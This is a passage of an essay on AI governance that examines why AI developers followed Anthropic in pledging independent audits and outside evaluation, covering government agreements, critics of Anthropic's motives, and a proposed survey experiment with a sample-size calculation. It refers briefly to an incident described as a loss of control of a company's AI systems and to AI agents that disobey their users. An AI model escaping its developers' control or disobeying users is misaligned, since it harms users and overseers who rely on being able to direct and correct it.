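The government became involved within three weeks. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump on internal controls and independent audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines for hiring auditors and setting up board committees.

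The White House agreement came too late to explain Altman's pledge, but it may well explain what OpenAI did in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme supports its commitments under the White House agreement. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. By then California was also suing the company over what the state called a loss of control of its systems. The government is the most obvious reason for Google, Meta and xAI to hire an auditor, because none of them had promised to match Amodei.

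Staff and customers may have pushed in the same direction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly resigned over the dangers of the technology shortly before the essay appeared. OpenAI fired three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was backing away from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Their criticism may have made a retreat more embarrassing, though the evaluators evidently still didn't get full access. Zuckerberg argues that the market matters more, because people won't use AI agents that disobey them and companies face significant liability for harm.

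I think OpenAI was willing to act mostly because of the incident and the pressure that followed, but the form and timing of its pledge were mostly due to Anthropic.

 Neither tells us whether Altman would have matched the same offer from Google or Meta.

### Critics of Anthropic's motives

A perceived mission can only help if people believe in it, and several prominent people don't. The Indian Express quotes the technology investor David Sacks, who told AI companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic". He argued that if they didn't want to build superintelligence, they could agree not to, without demanding regulation in return. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the companies seeking exemptions from competition law a cartel. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had said a week earlier that AI labs were stressing security problems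 because they planned to sell security products.

Others pointed to Anthropic's finances. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had confidentially filed draft documents for selling shares to the public. Alberto mentions readers who saw the essay as marketing ahead of that sale, although he chose to take Amodei at his word.

Amodei has answered some of this criticism. When Huang said Amodei thought only Anthropic could build AI safely and so wanted to control the industry, Amodei called it an "outrageous lie". In the September essay, he says Anthropic has kept arguing for regulation despite accusations of hype or attempted regulatory capture. In the second essay, he adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The unilateral pledge is also a partial reply to Sacks, since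 Anthropic made it without waiting for a law.

Like the volunteers who installed solar panels, Anthropic has acted as well as spoken, but giving METR access could also reassure investors and customers. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic acted from conviction or commercial interest, and it may have been both.

In his reply, Zuckerberg showed some of the irritation that people in the experiments showed towards anyone who seemed to claim moral superiority. He said Meta had delayed its model without calling for everyone else to do so first. But he approved of independent evaluators. Musk had been a vocal critic of Anthropic but still endorsed the essay. Distrust of Anthropic's motives evidently doesn't stop a rival from endorsing its ideas, though it might make the rival less willing to make sacrifices for them.

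### Why the laboratory is a poor guide here

Kumru and Vesterlund could compare eight sessions in which they had decided who went first. Only a handful of companies develop the most powerful AI models, and nobody randomly assigns which of them leads. These companies also watch one another and answer to the same governments, so five companies adopting a practice don't count as five independent observations.

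In the laboratory, a follower gains from the leader's sacrifice only through the shared project. A rival developer may also gain customers if Anthropic slows down, which gives it an extra reason not to copy Anthropic. But a rival can lose recruits or customers by not copying, and followers in a contribution game don't face that risk.

The companies have no agreed ranking. In Kumru and Vesterlund's model, players don't copy people of equal or lower rank just to be associated with them. OpenAI has little reason to consider itself lower in rank than Anthropic, so under that model Anthropic's status should have had no effect on OpenAI. A small developer that admires Anthropic might respond differently.

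Followers in the experiments also knew exactly what the leader had given. Rivals see what Anthropic announces, but not how freely METR's researchers can move around or what they ask to see. Any developer can therefore match the announcement and then do less, as chemical companies could under Responsible Care.

### How to test the effect of the originator

A survey experiment could hold the practice fixed, whereas in historical cases it varies. The participants would work on safety, policy or engineering at AI companies. Each would read the same short description of a practice their employer might adopt, except for one line saying which company already uses it. That company would be chosen at random from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and an unnamed leading developer, excluding the participant's own employer.

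The researchers could avoid deceiving participants by choosing practices that all the named companies really use, such as publishing a safety framework. This would measure the effect of naming a company known to use a practice, which is close to the effect of naming the company that introduced it. To study the second effect directly, they could invent a practice and ask participants to imagine that a given company had introduced it.

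Participants would rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend adopting the practice. Because a recommendation requires no commitment, the researchers could also ask them to divide a fixed number of staff between this practice and other safety work, and offer them a real guide to implementing the practice. Recording who takes the guide would add a small measure of behaviour to the measures of opinion.

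The experiment could also randomly vary the stated reason for the practice, to separate the effect of a company's mission from the effect of its name. Some participants would read that the company adopted the practice to protect the public, and others that it did so because customers wanted it. If the stated reason changes the ratings of Anthropic's practice, perceived motives matter. If only the name changes them, the explanation could be technical standing, regard among researchers or familiarity. Having participants rate each company on these would help distinguish between them.

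The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points between two names at the usual 5% level requires

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² ≈ 98

people for each name, or about 400 for the four versions. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about four times as many. That is a lot of people to recruit from a few companies, but each could judge several practices, with a different company named each time.

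The results would also have to be broken down by employer, because Anthropic's name might raise support among people at small developers and lower it among people at OpenAI, and an average would hide both effects. Even a clear result would show only what staff think, while executives and boards make the final decision.

Researchers could see whether those opinions carry over into decisions by tracking how new practices from several sources spread. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced one such practice in August 2026, a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make tests of proprietary models more trustworthy. The announcement came within three weeks of Anthropic's pledge, and both concern outside evaluation. Every six months, researchers could record whether each rival had endorsed, announced, written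 down or carried out each practice, and what it did when following the practice became expensive.
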